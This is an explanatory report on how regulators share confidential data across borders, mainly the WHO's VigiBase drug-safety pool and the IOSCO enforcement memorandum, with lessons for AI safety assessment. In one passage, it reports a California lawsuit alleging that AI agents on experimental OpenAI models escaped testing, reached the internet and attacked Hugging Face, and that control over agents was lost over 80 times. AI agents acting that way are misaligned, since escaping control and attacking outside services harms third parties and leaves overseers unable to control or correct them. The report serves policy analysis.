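# How regulators share confidential data internationally, and what AI assessment could borrow

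## Why regulators share confidential data, and why AI assessments lack it

Regulators collect much information that they are not allowed to publish. Drug makers tell medicines agencies about patients who fell ill, banks tell supervisors how much they have lent and to whom, and nuclear operators report the uranium they hold. Much of this information matters to people in other countries, so governments have set up ways to share it across borders while keeping it confidential. Five examples are the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug side effects, the memorandum under which securities regulators help one another investigate fraud, the hub where banking authorities combine data on the largest banks, the Basel Committee of banking supervisors' studies based on confidential bank filings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear inspections.

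Nothing on that scale exists for artificial intelligence. AI does have assessment bodies, which judge the state of evidence for governments but have no enforcement powers. The two most prominent work mostly from published sources. The companies that build the models hold much of the remaining evidence, and a few government offices hold some.

### Two assessments and what they had to work with

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led a writing team of more than 30 people for the second edition, published in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence published before December 2025 and makes no specific policy recommendations. The writers had full discretion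 over the text, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical comments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft, but the process did not require them to supply anything.

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, but much of that stays inside the company. They also run internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use. A researcher who wanted to check a developer's claims by building a comparable model would need hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments suggest that filtering training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, but an auditor who cannot see the data has a hard time judging whether a developer took that precaution. Bengio and colleagues also found only limited evidence on how well companies'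 safety practices work in the real world, because incident reporting is so sparse.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more official. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel has a narrow job, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, which is to synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report and add briefs on particular themes where members see a need. It may consult outside experts informally. It does not set or enforce rules, and its mandate under the resolution excludes military matters.

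Its first product, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July 2026, four months after the members first met. They write there that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Some laws do compel disclosure, they add, but without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. They would also like evidence on how people use AI systems after release, and they found no common standard that would let companies analyse usage without exposing users. Even on a point as basic as when developers hold back a dangerous model, the panel's references are the developers' own policy documents. (The United Nations (2026) has promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.)

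These two findings are largely one judgement. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its remark about goodwill. Bengio leads both efforts, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the earlier report. The judgement is well informed, and other sources support it.

The UN panel's mandate to synthesise "existing research" does not obviously prevent it from asking for confidential material, but it gives the panel no right to obtain any. The panel would also have to write its own rules for handling such material. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not set out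 how the panel should settle its procedures. Oweke also counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. He worries about undue influence, but those jobs would also give a competing company a decent reason to keep its secrets from the panel.

More data would not close every gap. The UN panel lists several questions it cannot answer with confidence, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks add up to growth across an economy and how AI will affect jobs. No company holds the answers to those questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Confidential evidence would help most with narrower questions: what went wrong, how often, what the tests showed before release, and whether the safeguards worked.

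### Who holds the rest

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorts the information that only companies can see into four groups: logs of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the datasets and methods used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal measurements of safety and reliability. Companies publish some of their test results, but these are often too vague to inform policy, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). Its review of leading developers' safety disclosures also found that developers rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and that methods were not standardised.

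The missing "before" test is a serious omission. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user will meet, while testing it without them shows what someone could do after stealing it or getting round its refusals. If only the safeguarded version is tested, a low score could mean that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that a filter is hiding it. Bowen and colleagues want the law to make companies disclose both sets of capabilities to approved government bodies. That would give national authorities the evidence, but an international panel would still lack it.

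Governments have started to collect their own evidence, and they do not publish all of it. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", to leave time for capability assessments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #77*). A month later the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but kept the framework itself private (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Outside assessors cannot judge a test result without knowing the test, so any published scores are of limited use if the method is private.

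A lawsuit against OpenAI shows some of what companies may tell a state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. (The state's press release says "at least 80".) These are a plaintiff's claims, but if the figure is right, an assessment body would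 want it. Instead, it went to a state law office and then into a court file. An assessor who relies on lawsuits will get such figures late, and only for companies that are sued.

### What makes the data confidential

Companies and regulators have four main reasons for secrecy, and a single document can raise all of them.

Trade secrets are the most familiar kind of confidential data. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A drug maker's production process qualifies, and an AI developer's training method may too. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their training data, including intellectual property, competition and security. They add that withholding these details can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A regulator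 who sees the data can tell whether this is happening, which a reader cannot learn from the company's public statement.

Removing the patient's name from a medical case report may not be enough to anonymize it if the report still includes their age, a rare disease and the date they were admitted to hospital. Conversations with a chatbot have the same problem, since people type their jobs, towns and illnesses into them.

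Another reason for confidentiality is market sensitivity, meaning that disclosure itself can cause harm. If depositors learn that a supervisor doubts a bank, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure of a bank that would have survived. Anyone who hears early can also trade on the news. Both risks fade with time, so a two-year-old figure on a bank's capital will seldom start a run.

Security is different because some information, such as the layout of a nuclear plant, stays dangerous for decades. AI evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities may have to prompt a model to carry out tasks involved in weapons development, and a full transcript of a successful test could serve as instructions. A description of a software flaw is just as hazardous, but only until someone repairs the flaw.

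These differences affect how a regulator can share data safely. Much market-sensitive data can be shared after a delay. Adding up many firms' figures can protect a trade secret if there are enough firms that nobody can work out any one firm's numbers. Neither method does much to make a transcript about weapons safe to share.

### Why share at all, and three ways of doing it

The most obvious reason to share confidential data is that one country often has too few cases to reveal a problem. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a country where 20,000 people take it should expect two cases, which doctors could easily put down to chance. On standard assumptions, the country has about a one in seven chance of having no cases at all. Fifty such countries together should expect 100. Countries also share data for reasons unrelated to the number of cases. A fraud investigator may need records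 held by a foreign bank, and a government may want evidence beyond its neighbour's word that a reactor is producing only electricity.

Each need has its own method:

- Exchange on request: one authority sends another specific information for a stated case, with no shared store, as when a securities regulator asks a foreign counterpart for a suspect's trading records.
- Pooling: several national authorities place data in one shared store, where analysts can study it together, as medicines agencies do with reports of suspected side effects.
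- Inspection by an international body: the body's own staff go and look, as when IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material at a plant to check what its government has declared.

Exchange on request exposes the least data, but the requesting authority must already know what it is looking for, so it is poor at finding problems nobody suspects. Pooling data can reveal such problems, but a leak from the pool would do great harm. Inspection is the only one of the three that does not rely on a national regulator to report honestly. It is also the most intrusive, and governments have to agree to let the inspectors in.

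### The rules of transfer

Suppose a bank reports its loans to the supervisor in its own country, and a central bank abroad wants to see the figures. The supervisor is the home authority, the national regulator that collects data from a firm under its own law and decides what to pass on. Supervisors generally owe a legal duty of secrecy, so to share the figures the home authority needs a legal gateway, a provision that permits a regulator to give confidential information to a named class of outside recipients.

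The wording of that class can determine whether a body may receive the data. A gateway for "foreign supervisory authorities" would cover the central bank if it supervises banks. It would probably not cover a UN panel of scientists, however careful they were with the data, because the panel has no supervisory role.

Once figures are shared through a gateway, a use limitation applies, which means the recipient may use them only for the purposes agreed when they were given. If the only agreed purpose was monitoring financial stability, the central bank's staff may not pass the figures to the tax office or use them in a research paper. Either would require originator consent, which is the supplying authority's approval to pass information on or put it to a new use. Requiring consent makes authorities more willing to share, but obtaining it is slow, and a single refusal can leave a gap in the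 data for a study that draws on 15 authorities.

Tiered access is a compromise between sharing everything and sharing nothing, in which different users see the same data at different levels of detail. A few analysts might see the loans of each named bank, while foreign supervisors might see totals by country and the public a single chart. Whoever decides what goes in each tier has a good deal of power over what everyone else can find out.

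Five questions bring out how any such arrangement works, and where it is weak.

- Who collects the data, and can they compel it? Figures that a firm must supply on a fixed form are worth more than figures it picked itself.
- What law permits the transfer? A memorandum between regulators may express goodwill without overriding a secrecy statute at home.
- Who sees what? The answer should cover the staff of the international body as well as the member authorities.
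- What comes out in public? An assessment body needs something that it can cite and that others can check, even if that is only a total.
- What happens after a breach? This one is easy to neglect. Someone may leak the data or use it for a forbidden purpose, or a member may take everyone else's information and quietly stop sending its own. International bodies seldom have the power to punish any of this, so the real penalty is often that the other members stop sharing with the offender, and a member that needs the data less than the others do has little to fear from that.

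## The WHO drug-safety database: pooling case reports

Through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme, national medicines authorities pool their reports of suspected drug side effects in one database, VigiBase. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a foundation in Sweden, maintains it. Members send in reports routinely, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

*Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone*, a study that uses the database, traces it back to the thalidomide disaster. Around 1960, women in many countries took thalidomide, a sedative, for morning sickness, and thousands of their babies were born with severely malformed limbs. Doctors in different countries were seeing the same injury but had no programme for comparing their cases. Ten countries started one in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which dates from 1978, runs the programme under an agreement between Sweden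 and WHO. It describes itself as an independent, self-funded non-profit with about 200 staff.

Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025, about 70% of which had arrived in the previous ten years. According to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, the reports come from more than 160 countries, and roughly four in five concern medicines rather than vaccines. The Uppsala centre counts more than 180 members, but that figure includes regions as well as countries.

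### From one patient to Uppsala

If a man in Kenya turns yellow a few weeks after starting a new blood-pressure drug, and his doctor finds liver damage, the drug may have caused it, or he may have caught hepatitis. The doctor needs only to suspect the drug to file a report and does not have to determine the cause first.

The report goes to Kenya's national centre, the home authority in this arrangement. Many countries also take reports from patients and drug companies. Staff at the national centre review the report and send it to Uppsala, where it joins those from other members. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* asks members to send reports at least once a quarter, and preferably more often. Members get access to the whole pool, early notice of possible problems, training, and software for storing and analysing their own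 reports. The software alone may be a good reason to join for a small agency that could not afford to build such a system.

VigiBase relies on a common template, E2B, to pool reports from different countries. Regulators and drug companies agreed the template through the International Council for Harmonisation, and the current version has 272 data fields. Two standard dictionaries, WHODrug for medicines and MedDRA for medical events, reconcile differences in wording. For example, Tylenol and Panadol are both paracetamol, so reports naming either one need to be linked to the same drug before a computer can count them together.

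Very few of those fields are compulsory. Under European guidance, a valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. "Identifiable" means only that the report contains some sign of a real person, such as an age or a sex. These minimal requirements encourage busy doctors to report, but they also allow many reports with little detail. Excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 77% of reports included the patient's age and only 6% included the patient's weight.

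Names have to be removed from reports along the way, and in the EU senders do this before a report enters EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the whole bloc. According to the *European Medicines Agency's Data Protection Notice for EudraVigilance Human (EV)* (2024), senders replace the personal details in each report with a code and keep the information that links the two. Nobody may try to identify the patient. The only exception is that a sender may go back to the original reporter with questions, which is useful if a case later looks important.

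The EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, but member states had no common policy on which details to mask in drug reports until July 2025. They wrote one after the EU's data protection supervisor audited EudraVigilance and recommended it, according to EMA's *Updates on EV*. The agency and national authorities checked whether safety work needed each field on the form. Senders must now mark 13 fields as withheld and leave another 11 blank, according to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026). Fields that help staff find side effects or spot duplicate reports stay in, even if they might help to identify someone.

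### The European route

Drug companies send their reports of reactions in the EU straight to EudraVigilance, which forwards each one to the authority in the country where the reaction happened. EMA then passes the European reports on to Uppsala.

Article 28c of the EU regulation that governs the agency requires it to make all reports of suspected reactions in the Union promptly available to WHO. Unlike most legal gateways, this one compels the regulator to share. The article also names the recipient, which avoids disputes over whether a foundation in Uppsala counts as a foreign regulator.

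The EU introduced the duty in a package of drug-safety laws adopted in 2010, but EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* dates the regular transfer from 2017. EMA first had to upgrade its database and consult Uppsala on the principles for sharing.

EMA and the Uppsala centre set the detailed conditions in an exchange of letters, and revised them in 2020 to fit EU privacy law and EMA's policy on who may see EudraVigilance data. Reviews that began in 2022 and 2024 and a new version of the access policy in 2025 left the conditions unchanged. This split is sensible because the statute settles whether the data should flow, while the two organisations can change the technical terms without going back to the European Parliament.

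The law says "all" reports, but Uppsala does not get all of each report. EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) gives a count of the fields open to each group of users:

| Part of the report | All fields | Uppsala | Drug companies and European academics | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 96 | 16 | 87 | 4 |
| Reaction | 21 | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| Drugs | 76 | 71 | 72 | 23 |
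| Test results | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Written account of the case | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sources and administration | 59 | 29 | 31 | 15 |
| Total | 272 | 134 | 228 | 53 |

Regulators inside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) see everything in a case report. The WHO centre in Uppsala gets nearly all the information about the drugs and most of the information about the reaction, but very little about the patient, and no test results or written account of what happened.

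Drug companies see more detail than WHO's own centre in Uppsala does. Postigo, Brosch and colleagues (2018) explain in *EudraVigilance Medicines Safety Database* that companies have a legal duty to monitor their products and that, at this level of detail, they see only cases involving their own substances. Uppsala receives reports on every drug and runs a database that authorities worldwide can search. Although the centre is in Sweden, EMA's policy classes it as an international organisation. Academics have to apply for the data and sign a confidentiality undertaking.

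Uppsala's staff can count a European case and compare it with others, but the missing fields will often prevent them from judging whether the drug was to blame. That judgment can depend on a liver test or on the patient's other medical problems. To get those details, the staff would have to ask the authority that holds the full report.

EMA sends Uppsala only the cases that arose in Europe. Postigo and colleagues found that 64% of the cases from ordinary medical use in EudraVigilance at the end of 2017 came from outside Europe. If EMA forwarded those as well, Uppsala would often receive the same American or Japanese case twice.

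### Who can see the pool

VigiBase has tiered access. Member centres can search and analyse the database directly, and at one time almost nobody else could. Marie Lindquist, then head of the Uppsala centre, described how that changed in *WHO Opens Its Database Of Medicines Side Effects To The Public* (Saez, 2015). Since about 1995, the centre had been contacting manufacturers when it saw a possible problem with a drug still under patent. The manufacturer could comment, and the centre later published the company's comments. Since 2012, summaries of the findings have also appeared in a WHO newsletter, which outsiders can cite.

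Paying users form another tier. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* lists drug companies, academics and the contract research firms that run studies for others among its customers. They can order a limited set of data for a particular study, for a fee meant to cover costs. Every release comes with a document describing the data's weaknesses.

Anyone can use VigiAccess, a free website that opened in April 2015, to look up a drug and see how many reports mention each suspected reaction, with totals by continent and age group. Researchers downloaded its basic figures on 24,152 drugs for *Real-world safety of tirofiban*. The site does not show individual cases, and in *VigiAccess API* the Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns against using it to compare the safety of different drugs. The centre also says there that it cannot release patients' exact ages or figures for single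 countries, because of data protection law and agreements among the programme's members.

Some of those members are much more open with their own data. The United States has let anyone download individual case reports since 2004 and adds new ones every quarter. The EU publishes up to 53 fields on each case that a doctor or patient reported voluntarily, but it replaces the name of the national authority that sent the report with "EEA Regulator" because the name could reveal the patient's country. VigiAccess shows less than either, which is unsurprising because a public tier for the whole pool has to be acceptable to cautious members as well as open ones. *Real-world safety of first-line enfortumab vedotin plus pembrolizumab in advanced urothelial carcinoma* used American data from a public website but needed a data use agreement to get reports from VigiBase.

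### Finding a signal

The database holds tens of millions of reports, too many for anyone to read, so analysts use statistics to find combinations of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected. Such a combination, called a signal, is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

One widely used measure is the information component, or IC. It compares O, the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction, with E, the number to expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

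E = (reports of the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of zero means there are as many reports as expected. Each extra point doubles that number, so an IC of 2 means about four times as many reports as expected.

The 0.5s keep tiny numbers from causing false alarms. If E is 0.01 and a single report comes in, the raw ratio is 100, but adding the 0.5s lowers it to about 3. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* gives this reason for the adjustment in a closely related measure, where it keeps analysts from raising an alarm over one or two reports.

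Analysts also need to know how far chance could have pushed the figure up. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives a standard approximation for the lower end of the 95% interval:

Lower bound = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

If the lower bound is above zero and there are at least three reports, the study counts the pair as a potential signal.

In a made-up example, a pool of 40 million reports has 10,000 that mention a particular drug, 20,000 that mention a particular kind of liver failure, and 22 that mention both. A member country that holds a twentieth of the reports has a single one that mentions both.

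| | Whole pool | One country |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the drug | 10,000 | 500 |
| Reports of the reaction | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| All reports | 40 million | 2 million |
| Expected together (E) | 5 | 0.25 |
| Observed together (O) | 22 | 1 |
| IC | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower bound | 1.3 | −2.8 |

The raw ratios are almost the same, at 4.4 for the pool and 4 for the country. But the pool has a clear signal, and the country has one sick patient and no way of telling whether it means anything. (An exact calculation puts the lower bounds at 1.4 and −2.8, so the approximation works well enough here.)

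The country would need three reports to get its lower bound above zero. If the drug is as harmful there as elsewhere, it should expect about 1.1 reports, which gives it roughly a one in ten chance of seeing three or more. Among twenty such countries, perhaps two would notice something, and the other eighteen would tell them that they had seen nothing unusual.

The statistical case for pooling is strong, but it is harder to show that the pool found a particular harm first, because every report in VigiBase has already passed through a national or regional authority that could have noticed the problem itself. The best evidence comes from EudraVigilance, a smaller pool. Postigo and colleagues report that the EU's drug-safety committee prioritised 82 signals in 2017, and that EudraVigilance data contributed to 63% of them. They also cite an EMA study which found that statistical screening could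 give significant early warning of side effects. The 63% figure shows that regulators act on pooled reports, but not that the pool found those signals first.

Researchers can also use VigiBase to answer questions that they couldn't answer with one country's reports. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* examined bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug together with a blood thinner. Few people take both, and the researchers chose VigiBase because they expected any one national system to have too few useful reports. The study reviewed old cases, so it isn't an example of early warning.

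### What the reports leave out

Most side effects never reach a database. A doctor may not suspect the drug or have time to fill in a form, and the patient may never go to a doctor. Nobody knows what share of cases gets reported for any given drug, and the share can jump after a news story. Who files the reports also differs between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that physicians wrote 70% of the reports in Japan's database, while consumers wrote more than half of those in the main American one. Lawyers, who presumably had their own reasons for reporting, sent in 2.5% of the American reports.

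The database also has no record of how many people took each drug without trouble. Twenty-two cases of liver failure would be alarming among 50,000 patients and might be unremarkable among 50 million. The IC gets round this by comparing reports with other reports, so it can show that a reaction is over-represented but cannot give a patient's risk. (A pool of AI incident reports would have the same problem unless it also recorded how much people used each system.)

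One weakness of the comparison is that a flood of reports about one product changes the expected numbers for all the others. About 14% of the reports in VigiBase concern Covid-19 vaccines, and Panajotovikj and Mestres left these out when they calculated signals. Suppose a vaccination campaign added five million reports to the pool in the example, and 20,000 of them mentioned liver failure. The expected number for the blood-pressure drug would rise from 5 to about 9, and the lower bound would fall from 1.3 to about 0.5, even though the drug would be just as dangerous as before.

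Duplicates push the figures the other way. A patient, a doctor and a drug company may each report the same case, and the copies do not always match. If the 22 reports in the example were 11 cases each reported twice, the lower bound would drop to 0.04, which is barely a signal. Estimates of how many reports are duplicates depend on the method. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared details such as the drug, the reaction, and the patient's age and sex, and their count fell about 7%, from 42.4 million to 39.5 million. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* excluded the reports that Uppsala had flagged as possible duplicates in data from December 2022, which were only 2% of the total. Any such method will miss some duplicates and remove some reports that are not duplicates. Privacy rules make duplicates harder to identify, since a patient's name and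 date of birth would be the easiest way to tell that two reports describe the same person.

Combining VigiBase with other databases can bring the duplicates back. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that about 11 million reports, more than half of those in the main American database, were also in VigiBase. A researcher who simply added the two databases together would count those cases twice.

A few regions supply most of the data. Excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, 44% of VigiBase reports come from the Americas, 27% from Europe and 21% from the Western Pacific, which includes Japan and China. WHO's African region has roughly one in seven of the world's people but supplies only 1.6% of the reports. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution on drug-safety monitoring that stresses the timely detection of signals, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*.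 Early detection will be difficult in places where very few people file reports.

Pooling can even hide a problem that affects only one of these smaller regions. Suppose the drug in the example harms only patients in Africa, perhaps because of a gene that is common there or another medicine that people take with it. The whole pool would show the 5 reports expected by chance and, say, 4 more from Africa. With 9 reports, the lower bound is about −0.4, so there is no signal. For Africa alone, only 0.08 reports are expected, so 4 reports give a lower bound of about 1.2, which is a signal.

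## The IOSCO memorandum: securities regulators exchanging case files on request

Unlike analysts who search VigiBase for unnoticed problems, a securities regulator investigating fraud has usually noticed the problem already. But the records that would prove it may be with a bank or broker in another country, where the regulator has no legal power to demand them.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of more than 95% of the world's securities markets. In 2002 it drew up a memorandum that lets any signatory ask any other for evidence. Until then, according to an IOSCO anniversary statement on the financial news site Mondo Visione, regulators had relied on cumbersome agreements between pairs of countries. The 131 regulators that have now signed would need 8,515 such agreements to cover every pair.

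### Following one request

Suppose someone buys a large block of shares in a Belgian company three days before a takeover bid raises the price by 30%. Belgium's regulator traces the orders to a broker in Singapore, whose client is a company registered in Belize. The regulator suspects insider dealing, which means trading on important information that the public does not have. It has no power over the broker, so it writes to Singapore's regulator.

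Paragraph 8 of IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), revised in 2012, lists what the letter must contain. The Belgians have to describe the facts, the purpose of the request, the help they want and why it would advance the case. They also have to name the laws the buyer may have broken and pass on anything they know about who holds the records. If the buyer must not find out, they should ask for special precautions. An appendix supplies a form with headings for all this and for practical details such as the period the documents should cover. In an emergency, the Belgians can telephone and send signed confirmation afterwards.

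The form is only loosely a common template. Most of its headings call for a written explanation, so nobody could add up the requests the way Uppsala adds up case reports. But having to explain why the records would help discourages fishing for information. The Belgians, for example, would struggle to justify asking for the files of every foreigner who traded through Singapore that month.

Under paragraphs 7 and 9, Singapore's regulator hands over anything relevant in its own files and makes the broker produce the rest. The records should be detailed enough to reconstruct the trades, including the time, price and amount of each, the person behind the account, and the money that went in and out. Officials in Singapore can also question the broker's staff under their own procedures, and a Belgian official may sit in and suggest questions if local law allows it. Singapore cannot refuse merely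 because the conduct would have been legal there. The Belgians will probably need to send a separate request to the regulator in Belize to learn who controls the Belize company.

Under paragraph 6(e), Singapore may refuse if helping would break its own law or if the request does not follow the memorandum's rules. It may also refuse if it has already started criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges, unless the Belgians show that they want a different kind of penalty. The widest ground for refusal is "public interest or essential national interest", which the memorandum does not define. A government could use it to protect a well-connected trader, though its regulator would still have to give reasons and consult the Belgians.

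Once the records reach Brussels, paragraph 10 limits their use to the purpose the Belgians stated and others within the same general framework, such as bringing civil proceedings against the buyer or helping prosecutors with a criminal case. Those proceedings can be public, so some of the records may come out in open court. If the file suggests that the buyer also evaded tax, the Belgians need originator consent from Singapore before using the records to pursue the tax evasion.

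Paragraph 11 requires both regulators to keep the request and the reply secret. Singapore may reveal Belgium's request only if it can't get the records otherwise, and only after consulting the Belgian regulator. If shareholders sue the buyer and a judge orders the Belgian regulator to hand over the Singapore file, the regulator must warn Singapore before it complies, and must claim any legal exemption it has. If the exemptions fail, it may hand over the file, so Singapore is relying on Belgian law as well as on the regulator's promise.

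Under paragraph 16, any signatory can leave on 30 days' written notice. It still has to deal with requests it received earlier, until the regulator that made them closes the case. The confidentiality rules also continue to cover whatever it received as a member, so withdrawing would not allow Belgium to publish the Singapore file.

### Why a document with no legal force works

The memorandum is not meant to create binding obligations or override domestic law, so if Singapore ignored the letter, Belgium could not sue under the memorandum.

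The legal force comes from each country's own statutes. Singapore's regulator uses Singapore law to make the broker produce the records, and that law must also permit the regulator to send them abroad. The memorandum works only if every signatory has such laws, so IOSCO checks them before it lets a regulator sign.

IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* takes applicants through the test. They answer nine questions and attach the laws that support each answer. They have to show that they can get bank records and can give them to a foreign regulator even when they have no interest in the case themselves. They must disclose any secrecy law or "blocking" law, meaning one that forbids sending information abroad, and explain why it would not stop them. They also have to explain what penalties their staff would face for a leak and which other agencies at home could get hold of a foreign regulator's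 documents. (Bank supervisors check one another's confidentiality rules too.)

One of seven verification teams, whose members have experience of enforcement and cross-border cases, compares the applicant's answers with the statutes and usually asks more questions. The team reports to a screening group, which makes a recommendation to three senior IOSCO chairs. The process takes several months. An applicant that the chairs reject can ask IOSCO's board to review the decision.

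The teams check whether an applicant has the powers it claims, but not whether it will use them when another regulator asks for help. IOSCO also warns applicants that the reviewers are not experts in their legislation, so the review depends a good deal on how fully an applicant explains it. The law can also change after a regulator has passed the test. European privacy rules now affect the transfer of personal data to regulators outside the European Economic Area, and IOSCO has had a separate arrangement for such transfers since 2019. By the end of 2024, 63 members had signed it.

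An applicant that fails learns which provisions it cannot meet. It can then commit to seeking the missing powers and be listed in Appendix B with other members that have done the same. IOSCO suggests that regulators use the findings to press for new legislation at home, and its screening group will look at a draft bill on request. The memorandum is not binding, but it can lead to changes in binding law because a regulator that lacks a required power cannot sign until its country provides it.

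Some countries have little reason to sign quickly. An offshore centre that attracts business by offering secrecy may receive many requests and make few, so it gains less from a promise of mutual help than Belgium does. IOSCO responded by tying membership to the memorandum, and from 2005 it expected new members with primary responsibility for securities regulation to sign. In 2010 it asked the members on Appendix B to qualify by January 1, 2013, and after that date it published the names of those that still had not.

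By then 97 members had signed and 28 had not. IOSCO (2013) drew up a timetable of penalties for the rest:

- From September 30, 2013, they could not nominate candidates for leadership positions.
- From March 31, 2014, IOSCO would ask any who already held such positions to step down.
- From June 30, 2014, they lost their places on policy committees.
- From September 30, 2014, they lost their votes.

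The following year, when 23 members had still not signed, IOSCO (2014) extended the committee ban to the board's other committees and task forces. It also gave technical help to regulators trying to qualify, so the later rise in signatures does not show whether the penalties or the help had more effect.

Some members added commercial pressure. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reported in 2013 that India required foreigners investing in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a separate agreement with India's regulator. Hong Kong expected foreign companies seeking a stock-market listing there to come from places with reasonable arrangements for regulatory cooperation. Rules like these burden businesses, and a parliament is more likely to listen to businesses than to a regulator that has lost a committee seat.

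Belize is the latest country to go through the process. Its securities regulator, the FSC, became an associate member of IOSCO in May 2024 and signed the memorandum in December 2025 after passing the screening (FSC of Belize, 2026). By January 12, 2026, it was a full member with a vote. IOSCO expects its members to cooperate even if they have not signed, but before December the Belgians in the example could not be sure Belize had the power to name the company's owner.

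Signatories that stop cooperating face penalties too. The other signatories can recommend a full peer review, a public notice of non-compliance, suspension or expulsion, and the same three chairs decide. The memorandum sets no timetable for these steps. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* describes a compliance handbook, in effect since October 2024, that sets a timetable and creates a group to make the first decisions on cases.

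### How much regulators use it

Regulators made 56 exchanges under the memorandum in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021, according to the anniversary statement on Mondo Visione. The latest count, for 2024, is 6,359, which brought the total since the start to about 63,000. If the 2024 exchanges were spread evenly, each pair of signatories would have made fewer than one, which would hardly justify negotiating thousands of separate agreements.

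IOSCO (2026) reported 131 signatories in February. The number had probably not changed by the annual meeting in May, because Belize was still the latest to join, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

Exchanges under the memorandum rose by 15% between 2021 and 2024. The number of signatories grew only from 129 in 2022 to 130 at the end of 2024, so most of the increase must have come from existing signatories using the memorandum more. IOSCO expects exchanges to keep rising as more regulators sign.

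The number of exchanges is good evidence that regulators find the memorandum useful, but weaker evidence that it helps catch criminals, because it does not measure how many requests produced nothing or how long the answers took.

### The enhanced version

Investigators now want more than bank and trading records. In 2017 IOSCO opened a second memorandum to signatures, with powers that the first does not require. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains what each power involves, and most turn out to be narrower than they sound:

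| Power | What the regulator must be able to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit papers | Obtain and share auditors' working papers and communications | It may have to go through a court or prosecutor |
| Attendance | Seek a penalty for a witness who does not turn up | The witness may still refuse to answer |
| Freezing assets | Freeze assets for a foreign regulator, or explain how to get them frozen | It need not have the power to freeze them itself |
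| Internet records | Obtain a subscriber's name, payment details and connection times | Existing records only, without the content of messages |
| Telephone records | Obtain details of who called whom, when and for how long | Existing records only, without the content of calls |

Signatories with the internet and telephone powers must also be able to share recordings that the firms they regulate already hold, and those recordings do include the content of communications.

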